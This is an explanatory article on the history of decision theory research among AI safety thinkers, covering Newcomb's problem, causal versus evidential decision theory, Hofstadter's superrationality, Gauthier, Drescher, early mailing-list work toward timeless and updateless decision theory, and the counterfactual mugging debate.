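# The history of decision theory research in the AI safety community

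## What is Newcomb's problem, and why did people worried about AI take it up?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure of the outcome. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed most of it during the twentieth century. In the early 2000s, a smaller group took it up because they were worried about AI. They expected machines to overtake human intelligence, feared what would follow, and suspected that the standard theories of rational choice would fail when the agent was a computer program. They argued about this on mailing lists and blogs, and later at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. Much of their work goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money.

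### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed which she will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

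| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by the MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets its accuracy at 99%, which makes the arithmetic easy.

Both sides in the dispute accept the same general rule, which is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and in these examples one dollar counts as one unit. To find the expected utility of an act, she takes each outcome it might have, multiplies the utility of that outcome by its probability if she performs the act, and adds up the results:

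EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The words "if act" matter because the probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He forgets that studying raises his chance of passing. There are two ways to make the probabilities depend on the act, and they nearly always give the same results in everyday life but give different ones in Newcomb's problem.

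Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. She treats her own act as a piece of evidence and asks how well off she probably is, given that she did this. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

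So she takes one box. The predictor could be far worse and she would still do so. If its accuracy is p, one box is worth 1,000,000p and two boxes are worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, and the first figure is larger whenever p exceeds 0.5005. A predictor that barely beats a coin toss is enough. (The method does have a gap. An agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes cannot do the first sum at all, because nobody has defined a probability conditional on an event of probability zero.)

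Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. She holds fixed whatever her act cannot influence, including the contents of the opaque box. If q is her probability that the box is full, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so she takes both. If she understands her own reasoning, she also knows that the predictor will have foreseen it, and she should put q at about 1%. She then values taking both boxes at $11,000 and taking one at $10,000. A follower of EDT also values taking both at $11,000, but values taking one at $990,000.

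The causal argument has the same form as the student's bad one, since both claim that one act is better whichever way the world is. Its defenders say that the resemblance is superficial, because studying changes the chance of a pass, while choosing a box doesn't change whether the predictor put money there earlier. Their opponents point out that one-boxers end up rich. Causal theorists usually reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, that Newcomb's problem is an odd case in which somebody has arranged to reward irrational people.

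Neither camp has persuaded the other. Martin Gardner put the puzzle to the readers of *Scientific American* in 1973, and Nozick reported on their letters in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the other writers proposed to cheat or denied that the situation was possible. Professional philosophers favoured two boxes by 39% to 31% in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Nozick also explained that two-boxers expect to leave with $1,000 and still think it right to take both boxes, although they are commonly misread as hoping to outwit the predictor.

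### Three more cases

The smoking lesion problem is the standard reason to doubt that making more money in Newcomb's problem is enough to justify EDT. Imagine that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a lesion in the arteries causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smokers then get cancer more often, but quitting does not lower a smoker's risk. Suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of CDT smokes. A follower of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Nozick had made the same point with a man who gives up an academic career for baseball because a taste for scholarship goes with a fatal gene that he may have inherited. In Gardner's column, Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". Some defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence", which says that an agent who notices her own craving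 already has the evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds no more. But as Yudkowsky and Soares note, this version of EDT also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The second case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Here the second player is a psychological duplicate of the first, reasoning in the same way in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same. A follower of CDT defects because she cannot affect her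 copy's choice, and her copy defects too. A follower of EDT cooperates because her cooperating is strong evidence that her copy will also cooperate.

Both CDT and EDT do badly in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, an agent who follows CDT would not pay, because she would gain nothing by it. An agent who follows EDT would also refuse, because she already knows she is safe and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. If the driver misjudges 1%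 of each kind of passenger, those who would pay lose an average of $10,990, compared with $990,000 for those who would not.

An agent who wanted to do as well as possible across all four cases would take one box, smoke, cooperate with her copy and pay the driver. Neither theory leads to all four choices, and the people at MIRI made it their aim to find a single rule that does.

### Why the cases are less fanciful for a program

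Human readers can easily dismiss these puzzles, because nobody can predict a stranger's choices with 99% accuracy and nobody has an exact duplicate. Decision theorists have long replied that weaker versions are common among people, for instance when two players in a prisoner's dilemma know that they think alike.

These situations are closer to ordinary events for software. Anyone with access to a program can copy it, and two copies of a deterministic program give the same output when they receive the same input. Anyone with the source code can try to predict what the program will do, most simply by running it beforehand on the choice it will face. Prediction is harder if the program draws random numbers or reacts to details that the predictor cannot reproduce, but Newcomb's problem only requires accuracy above 50.05% when the stakes are a million against a thousand. The hitchhiker can only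 promise to pay, but a program that can edit its own code could, while still in the desert, turn itself into a program that pays.

Yudkowsky took up the puzzle while writing about self-modifying AI. It mattered to him because, as he observed in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an AI that takes both boxes will rewrite itself to take one if it considers in advance that it might face such a choice. CDT recommends the rewrite because changing the code before the predictor examines it has a causal effect on the prediction. The AI's expected payoff is therefore about $990,000 if it becomes a one-boxer and about $11,000 if it stays as it is.

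An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not want to replace its own decision procedure even if it could. Newcomb-like problems are decisions whose outcome depends on both the act itself and a prediction or copy of the chooser's decision. An agent that follows CDT and expects to face such problems is not reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT would recommend dropping CDT for future dilemmas but keeping it for any already under way. The rewritten agent would take one box if the predictor examined it after the rewrite and two boxes if the predictor examined it before, even though the boxes and the sums are the same.

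The same test helps distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion, which has a similar structure. In both, a background fact that the agent cannot now change determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand. A follower of CDT would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the prediction, because the predictor responds to a model of her decision. She would turn down a binding commitment never to smoke, because it would not affect the lesion. Yudkowsky had used this contrast to argue that an agent can consistently take one box and smoke.

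Causal decision theorists can accept most of this without giving up their theory. Some hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to act on it when the time comes, just as it could be rational to make yourself irrational if someone were rewarding irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares cite two philosophers, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a decision procedure rational only if it endorses its own use. Part of this disagreement is about the word "rational", but however the word is defined, a machine that can edit itself may not keep using the decision theory its designers install.

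Yudkowsky pursued the question at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit he had co-founded to work on advanced AI, which took the name MIRI in January 2013. He published his early essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog where he wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 he used those essays to seed LessWrong, a community blog where much of the later argument took place. The group's theory did not reach a leading philosophy journal until 2020, when the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). Most of the dates below up to 2018 come from Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*.

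| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2002 | Hal Finney, in a mailing-list discussion, raises ideas close to what became timeless decision theory (TDT) |
| March 2006 | Wei Dai posts an early form of what became updateless decision theory (UDT) to the everything-list, a mailing list |
| May 2006 | Gary Drescher publishes the book *Good and Real*, which defends one-boxing |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky publishes *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* |
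| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| March 2009 | Vladimir Nesov introduces the "counterfactual mugging", a new test case |
| August 2009 | Wei Dai describes the first full version of UDT on LessWrong; Yudkowsky outlines TDT there |
| February 2010 | Wei Dai revises UDT so that the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky publishes TDT as a paper |
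| August 2010 | Vladimir Slepnev describes on LessWrong an agent that chooses by searching for proofs |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| November 2014 | MIRI opens the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum for technical discussion |
| October 2017 | Yudkowsky and Soares present functional decision theory (FDT) to academic readers |
| July 2018 | The Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, opens in beta |
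| May 2020 | The *Journal of Philosophy* publishes the paper by Levinstein and Soares |
| 2024 | MIRI's agent foundations team, which had housed the decision theory work, comes to an end |

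## Which of the ideas existed before the blog debates?

Yudkowsky had held most of his position on Newcomb's problem for at least five years when he wrote about it on his blog in 2008. He had set it out on a mailing list in May 2003, in a thread about a 1983 argument for cooperation. Others had worked on related ideas in the meantime, and most parts of the later theories existed before anyone combined them.

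### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote a column for *Scientific American*, made the 1983 argument. In his June column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he described a one-round prisoner's dilemma that he had given to twenty friends. Each friend sent him a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. For each pairing, the magazine paid two cooperators $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Hofstadter told his friends not to confer, and to aim only to get as much money as possible for themselves.

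Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do. If k of the other nineteen cooperate, a cooperator gets 3k dollars and a defector gets 5k + (19 − k) = 19 + 4k dollars. But if all twenty defect for this reason, each gets $19, while each would have got 19 × $3 = $57 if all had cooperated.

Hofstadter thought that rational players should cooperate. He argued that people who face the same problem and rely on reasoning alone must reach the same answer, just as a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39, though neither influences the other. So either all rational players cooperate and get $57 each, or all defect and get $19 each, and every player prefers $57. He called players "superrational" if they reason like this and count on one another to do the same. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport had put forward much the same argument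 in 1966 but did not press it. Randomising does not improve the result. If both players in a two-person game cooperate with the same probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest when p is 1.

Hofstadter held that the argument still works when the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes, which brings the game very close to Newcomb's problem. He compared this to a case where the envelopes hold other people's answers to a division problem. Someone who corrects her own answer from 49 to 39 at the last moment changes her mind about what the others wrote, but she doesn't imagine that their answers have just changed.

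His friends were not persuaded. Fourteen defected and six cooperated:

- Each defector got 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43
- Each cooperator got 5 × $3 + 14 × $0 = $15

At least three of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to superrationality. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, another friend did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and a third tossed a coin. Martin Gardner, who had introduced the magazine's readers to Newcomb's problem ten years earlier, said the game reminded him of that problem and defected "with a sigh of regret".

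A superrational player would have earned less by cooperating than by defecting in that group. Any one of the six cooperators could have switched to D and received 5 × $5 + 14 × $1 = $39 instead of $15. Hofstadter's reasoning applies to ideal thinkers who all know that the others are ideal too. He gave no rule for a mixed group, but one can be worked out from his payoffs. Suppose that some of the twenty reason the same way, and so make the same choice, while everyone else defects regardless. Members of this block earn more by cooperating only if there are at least eight of them, because each then collects 7 × $3 = $21 from the others, compared with $19 if the whole block defected. If six outsiders cooperate regardless, the block needs ten members. A usable theory would have to specify how similar another person's reasoning must be to count as the same, so that a player could work out how large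 her block is.

Similarity can also work against cooperation. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, invented a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back pays more on average only if each of the other nineteen is more than about 89% likely to hold back too. A player who notices herself wavering has reason to think the others are wavering too, which gives her more reason to push. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt".

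The same column contains an early version of an idea that became central to updateless decision theory (UDT). An oil trillionaire offers twenty people a chance at a billion dollars, which goes to whoever sends him a telegram if only one person does. Superrational players win nothing if they all send one or all stay silent, so Hofstadter proposes that each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. This gives about a 38% chance that exactly one person sends. A player whose roll goes against her can no longer win by following the plan, so she seems to have no reason not to send a telegram anyway. Hofstadter answers that if she would do that, she never really decided to abide by the die. He judges the plan by its chances before the roll and expects her to keep to it afterwards.

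### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Hofstadter's players knew only that the others were bright, whereas the philosopher David Gauthier considered people who can partly tell what sort of person they are dealing with. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for her, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people whom she expects to cooperate, as long as she gains from the arrangement, and defects against everybody else. Gauthier argued that a self-interested person should choose to be a constrained maximiser and then act on that disposition, even when she could get more by cheating.

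Hofstadter's payoffs can show when this is worthwhile. Suppose a player meets a constrained maximiser, recognises him as one, and knows he will read her own disposition correctly with probability a. If she is a constrained maximiser too, she gets $3 when he reads her correctly and cooperates, and nothing when he misreads her and defects, so she expects 3a dollars. If she is a straightforward maximiser, she defects, and gets $5 when he misreads her and $1 when he doesn't, so she expects 5 − 4a dollars. She therefore expects more as a constrained maximiser when a is above 5/7, or about 71%. Gauthier's own calculation also allows for the share of constrained maximisers in the population, since the disposition brings little benefit to someone who rarely meets another constrained maximiser.

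The standard objection is that a rational disposition can produce irrational acts. Derek Parfit had described a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to hurt the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Likewise, a constrained maximiser may profit from her disposition and still needlessly give up $2 each time she cooperates with someone who was going to cooperate anyway. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point about Newcomb's problem. He writes on his blog that if you bind yourself beforehand to take one box, your later self is an automaton that carries out a plan and doesn't make a decision.

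Gauthier replied that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have. Yudkowsky and Soares later adopted a similar standard, self-endorsement, for decision procedures. A later assessment, included in the notes to *Timeline of decision theory*, puts Dai's work "in the wake of" a 1994 paper in which Gauthier recommended choosing a policy for all situations at once.

But Gauthier's constrained maximiser benefits through ordinary cause and effect, because other people detect her disposition and respond to it. His argument gives her no reason to cooperate with an exact copy in another room who cannot observe her. He was also vague about how people detect one another's dispositions. Later work on program equilibrium made that step precise by having players submit programs that can read each other's source code.

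### Drescher's link without a cause

The case of the unobserved copy requires a connection between two choices other than cause and effect. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) had imagined a universe whose two halves match perfectly, so that whenever he throws a stone, his double in the other half throws one too. He can ensure that a bird is killed there by killing one here. He called this ability to ensure something without causing it "quasi-causing".

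Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, developed the same idea more fully. *Good and Real* (Drescher, 2006) argues that consciousness, choice and ethics are all compatible with a mechanical universe. He calls a person in such a universe a choice machine. She uses a model to predict what would happen if she took each available action, compares the results, and takes the action with the best one. The laws of physics may have settled her action long ago, but the comparison is part of how they settle it, so it still affects what she does.

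The choice then depends on how the machine works out what "would" happen. Most people assume that it should trace the effects of each action and hold everything else fixed. Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* challenges this assumption with an example. If physics is deterministic, the state of the universe a billion years ago either was or was not of the kind that leads to Drescher raising his right hand today. If he would like it to have been of that kind, he only has to raise his hand. He hasn't changed the past, but what he does now is reliably related to what the past was like, and he can use that relation as a means to an end.

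Drescher called such a relation "subjunctive". In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box is a means to its having been full. In a prisoner's dilemma between similar reasoners, cooperating is a means to the other player's cooperation, because the right choice for one is also the right choice for the other. He saw this as the sound core of Kant's ethics and of the question "How would I like it if others treated me that way?"

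Drescher's account does not say clearly enough which relations an agent may use. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is correlated with having the lesion, and Drescher must explain why abstaining is not a means to having healthy arteries. Readers on LessWrong complained that his subjunctive relation behaved much like a causal one, and that they could not see what made it more than a correlation. Drescher came to regard the account as inadequate. In August 2009 he proposed a replacement on LessWrong, "metacircular decision theory", which he later abandoned too.

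### The mailing lists

Meanwhile, a few programmers had reached similar questions through the idea that all possible universes exist. One was Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose 1998 proposal for a digital currency, b-money, was later cited in the bitcoin white paper. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists January 1998 as the month he launched the everything-list, a mailing list for people who took the idea seriously. If all possible universes do exist, each mind exists in many places at once, and a person who asks what will happen if she does something is asking what will happen in all of those places.

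The first question was how to count the copies. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, compared one computer running an AI program with two computers running the same program on the same inputs. He supposed that the two together should contribute twice as much conscious experience, but asked whether this would still be true if the second machine merely copied the state of the first after every step. A week later he sketched an answer that Hal Finney, another cryptographer on the list, wrote up as *Summary of UDASSA*. In this proposal, a universal computer runs a program made of random bits. The weight of any pattern of information, including the pattern that makes up one moment of somebody's experience, is the probability that the computer prints it. Patterns that a short program can produce get more weight. A person should then expect to be a given observer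 in proportion to that observer's weight.

This gave Dai a prior (the probabilities an agent holds before observing anything) over every place where the agent's mind might be running. UDT also needs a prior, but the 1999 idea was about what an observer should expect to see and had no rule for what she should do. Dai later gave it up, and posted two arguments against it in September 2007.

In April 2002, Dai (2002), in *decision theory papers*, asked who else on the list was interested in decision theory for a world in which all universes exist. He recommended a textbook on causal decision theory and two papers, one of which dealt with agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. Finney (2002), in *Re: being inside a universe*, admitted that until he opened the textbook he had not known what decision theory was, and had wondered how anyone could build a theory around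 picking the best outcome.

On 15 July, Dai (2002) posed the "amnesiac prisoner's dilemma" in *SSA and game theory*. Two players get one year in prison each if both cooperate and five years each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. Neither can remember which of the two players he is. Dai noted that a player who thinks of himself as both people at once would cooperate, but he thought this was counterintuitive. Mutual cooperation is also not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could shorten his own sentence by defecting while the other cooperated.

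Two days later, Finney (2002) objected in *Re: SSA and game theory* that this test assumes the other player might choose differently from oneself. If the players are copies of one deterministic program, down to the state of their random number generators, the other player can no more act differently than a reflection in a mirror can. Only two of the four outcomes in the table are then possible, and mutual cooperation is the better one.

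Finney then analyzed Newcomb's problem in the same way. In his version, the chooser is a deterministic program. The predictor runs it until it chooses, rewinds it, fills the boxes according to that choice, and runs it again. The program cannot tell which run it is in, so it should assign a 50% chance to being in the first, where its choice causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in one box or leave that box empty. The other box holds $1,000. If the program cares about the final payout in both runs, choosing one box gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 and gives up 0.5 × $1,000. Finney suggested that even a causal decision theorist might take one box under these conditions.

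This argument is still good, but it only works if the predictor runs the whole program in a way that feels the same from the inside as the real run. A predictor that reasons about the code or judges from past cases never produces that earlier run. The theories of 2009 dropped the condition that the predictor must run the program. Dai replied to Finney that he agreed, but neither followed it up, and Dai forgot the exchange until he came across it years later.

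The next step came on Extropians, a mailing list for people who looked forward to radical changes in technology and human nature. Finney had reported there what he took to be the consensus of game theorists, that cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is irrational even though it pays, just as taking one box is. On 20 May 2003, Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: Status of Superrationality*, replied that the consensus was wrong and that the problem "requires a timeless formulation of decision theory", with ordinary decision theory as a special case. He based this on what he called the Golden Law, which has two parts:

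- **Descriptive:** identical or sufficiently similar decision processes in different places give identical or correlated outputs.
- **Prescriptive:** you should choose as if your decision controlled the output of the mathematical object that represents your decision system, and not only the one physical copy that is you.

Yudkowsky had already worked through the idea on another list, for researchers in artificial general intelligence. He argued there that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, would do badly in prisoner's dilemmas because it cannot reason about itself. He also explained that the Golden Law doesn't require altruism. An agent who cares only about her own payoff will still cooperate with a sufficiently similar player, because she does better if they both cooperate.

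The prescriptive part of the 2003 message is essentially timeless decision theory (TDT), though it doesn't use that name. Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary of TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) is that an agent should choose as though she controls the logical output of the computation she implements. The 2003 message lacked a method for applying this idea. Yudkowsky gave no way to measure whether agents were "sufficiently similar", a gap also present in Hofstadter's work. He also didn't explain how to work out what else would be true if a fixed mathematical object had a different output. In TDT, he tried to solve this second problem by adding the computation's output to a diagram of causes and effects.

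Yudkowsky credited Dai with an "even simpler" formulation: compare the state of the multiverse given that you choose A with its state given that you choose B. It is simpler partly because it leaves "given that" unexplained. If the phrase means ordinary conditional probability, the formulation is evidential decision theory, which recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The Golden Law avoids that recommendation because a lesion is not a copy of anybody's decision process.

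Dai returned to the subject on the everything-list in March 2006. Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, treats the agent as a piece of mathematics and gives the steps that an ideal decision would take:

1. Identify the mathematical structure that is you at this moment.
2. Identify all the larger structures that contain it.
3. Decide which of those you care about.
4. For each option, deduce what would follow in each of those structures if you took it.
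5. Take the option whose consequences you prefer overall.

He proposed this as an ideal for an AI to strive for. The agent is in all of the larger structures, so she never asks which one she is "really" in. Step 3 turns that apparently factual question into one about her preferences.

One member of the list objected that the agent seemed to be both a mathematical structure and something outside it making choices. If the agent is mathematics, the member argued, it should be able to deduce what it will do. Dai answered that an agent can find out its decision only by making it. If some method let an agent predict its own decisions, somebody could build an AI that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of what was predicted, so the method would fail. The researchers who later wrote agents that search for proofs about their own actions had to deal with this problem in detail.

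Dai later called the 2006 post a "proto-UDT". Nearly all the difficulty is in step 4, and he offered no way to carry it out. The post also identifies the agent with a single moment of experience, so everything she has observed is already part of who she is. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, his LessWrong post of August 2009, Dai separated the agent's source code from its input, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data. This separation made it possible to ask what the same program should do if it had seen something else.

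## What did the blog debates of 2008 and 2009 establish?

On 31 January 2008, Yudkowsky set out his view of Newcomb's problem in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He gave his reasons for wanting a new decision theory and wrote that he had worked one out, but he did not present it, saying that it would take "a small book" to explain. He had shelved it because he wrote slowly and had a more important book to write, and he would return to it only if someone agreed to accept it as a PhD thesis. Readers spent much of the next two years arguing about his reasons for wanting a new theory.

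### Winning as a test

Yudkowsky's main premise was "Rational agents should WIN," meaning that they should get whatever they value, which might include other people's happiness or the state of the world in a million years. Philosophers usually began with an idea of what a reasonable choice looks like, and then had to explain why reasonable people leave Newcomb's problem with only $1,000. Yudkowsky wanted to begin with the people who leave with the most money, ask what sort of agent does so, and base his idea of a reasonable choice on that. He would give up even Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics he trusted most, if it systematically earned less than some alternative purely because of the decisions it led to.

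Yudkowsky rejected the usual reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. He argued that Omega, his name for the predictor, isn't prejudiced against a two-boxer's way of thinking, because it pays everyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. He agreed that a predictor could be unfair if it paid only people born with a particular gene, or only people who list their options in English and pick the last one in alphabetical order.

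He then took on a more careful reply by James Joyce, from a 1999 book on causal decision theory. In Joyce's version of the problem, a psychologist offers people $1,000, having already paid $1,000,000 into the account of anyone he expected to refuse. Rachel accepts and Irene refuses, so Irene is rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type to refuse, but explains that she envies Irene's options. Irene was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel was choosing between nothing and $1,000, and took the $1,000.

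Yudkowsky answered that a rational agent never envies another person's "mere choices". She may envy someone's genes or cheerful temperament, because she can't choose those. But Rachel could have refused the money just as Irene did, so his advice was "Just do the act you envy."

Rachel can reply that she envies only the money, and that refusing the $1,000 on the day would not have gained her anything. The envy test counts against her only if the million should be credited to the choice, which is what the two sides disagree about.

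Judging decision theories by who ends up rich has the same weakness. In the smoking lesion problem, people who abstain do better on average because fewer of them have the lesion, but Yudkowsky thinks the agent should smoke. He can say that smokers should envy the abstainers' lack of the lesion, not their choice to abstain. That seems right, but he needs a theory to distinguish the advantages that come from a choice from those that merely accompany it. He conceded that the essay was not a "knockdown criticism" of CDT. By April 2009 he was also considering dropping the slogan, because readers took it to mean that anyone who called himself a rationalist would get whatever he wanted.

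### Testing acts or testing theories

In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), the philosopher Preston Greene made the criterion more precise by treating it as an experiment. An experimenter varies one thing and controls for everything it does not affect. If she varies the act, she holds the prediction fixed, and people who take both boxes always get $1,000 more. If she varies people's decision theory before the predictor examines them, those whose theory leads them to take one box tend to get $1 million and the others $1,000. Both are findings about cause and effect. Greene concludes that the two camps disagree about which variable to test, and that the long argument over how to define expected utility is a distraction.

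This version also gives the answer Yudkowsky wants in the smoking lesion problem. If the experimenter assigns decision theories at random, the lesion will be equally common among smokers and abstainers, and the smokers will end up with $1,000 more.

The winning criterion therefore still works as a way to rank decision theories, which a designer needs when choosing one for a machine that others will later predict. It is less clear that the criterion shows which act is rational. In a LessWrong discussion in 2010, a critic argued that the one-boxer wins because of her disposition, not her decision. Gauthier's critics had made the same objection to his constrained maximisers. Greene's experiment can't settle this, because a two-boxer can accept both of its results and still say that the test on acts is the one relevant to what to do now.

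Another objection is that the best disposition depends on what the agent is likely to meet. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2010) pointed out that one-boxers are sure to do better only if they face nothing but Newcomb's problem. He imagined a two-boxing philosopher who becomes dictator and kills everyone who is not disposed to take both boxes. A reader of Schwarz's blog later replied that everyday cooperation often resembles Newcomb's problem, while people seldom meet anybody who takes revenge on one-boxers. That reply depends on how common the two situations are. An agent who expected the dictator could still win by becoming a two-boxer, so Pruss's case is compatible with the criterion, but it undermines the hope that one disposition will win everywhere.

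EDT fails the test too. Greene describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. Followers of CDT and EDT would take all the money they saw, so the predictor usually leaves one box empty. An agent who would leave a visible $1,000 behind usually finds the million in the other box, so she chooses well by the winning criterion. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls people who favour leaving the $1,000 "insane", and Schwarz uses the same word for such advice in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

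### Counterfactual mugging

The agent with the transparent boxes gets a million dollars, but *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted by the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov (2009) on 19 March 2009, describes a case in which she gets nothing. Omega tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega is honest and predicts her correctly.

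| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent who would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| An agent who would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent who pays gets an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Agents who pay still do better on average if Omega is imperfect, as long as it is more than 50.5% accurate and equally accurate about agents who pay and agents who don't. But the agent knows that the coin has landed tails, so paying now costs her $100 and gains her nothing.

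Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so she could not have signed a contract beforehand that would fine her $1,000 for refusing. She will never meet Omega again, so she cannot profit from a reputation for paying. If quantum mechanics means that the world constantly splits into branches, the coin lands tails in almost all of them, so she can't justify paying on the grounds that another version of her is collecting the $10,000. He then asked whether paying was "an example of winning".

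Similar cases already existed. Drescher's *Good and Real* has one with two simulations, in which the agent must work out for herself how the coin fell, and Drescher said Nesov's version made the point more clearly. Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley, had devised another by 2007, about a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day. But Nesov's was the one that caused an argument. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from that July, describes it as the "biggest hornet's nest" its author had seen on the site.

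People who agreed about Newcomb's problem had different reasons for taking one box, and those reasons conflict in counterfactual mugging. Some took one box because one-boxers leave with more money, but after tails, refusers have more. Others treated their choice as evidence that the box was full, but paying Omega isn't evidence of anything good, since the agent already knows how the coin fell. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* accordingly lists both EDT and CDT as refusing. Only those who took one box because they would have wanted to commit to it in advance had the same reason to pay. Yudkowsky's envy test doesn't settle the question, because the payer envies the refuser's choice after tails and the refuser envies the payer's after heads.

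Those who would pay asked the doubters to imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000 if it had not predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and to be that sort of person you have to pay when asked. The day after Nesov's post, in the discussion of *precommitting to paying omega*, a reader quoted MBlume's rule that an agent should take any action her past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and her present preferences. MBlume noticed that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would land tails, and so would not have committed to paying. The rule recommends paying only if the past self knows about Omega but not about the toss, and MBlume had no principled way to specify such a past self.

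Sceptics answered that an agent can only precommit before the toss. Afterwards she knows something her earlier self did not, and a rational person uses what she knows. One sceptic suggested keeping the $100 and then, if more such offers seemed likely, turning yourself into someone who pays. A self-modifying program that follows CDT would do the same, so an AI that expected offers like Omega's would soon turn itself into one that pays. This is a good reason to build an AI that pays, but it does not show that an agent disposed to refuse should pay after losing the toss.

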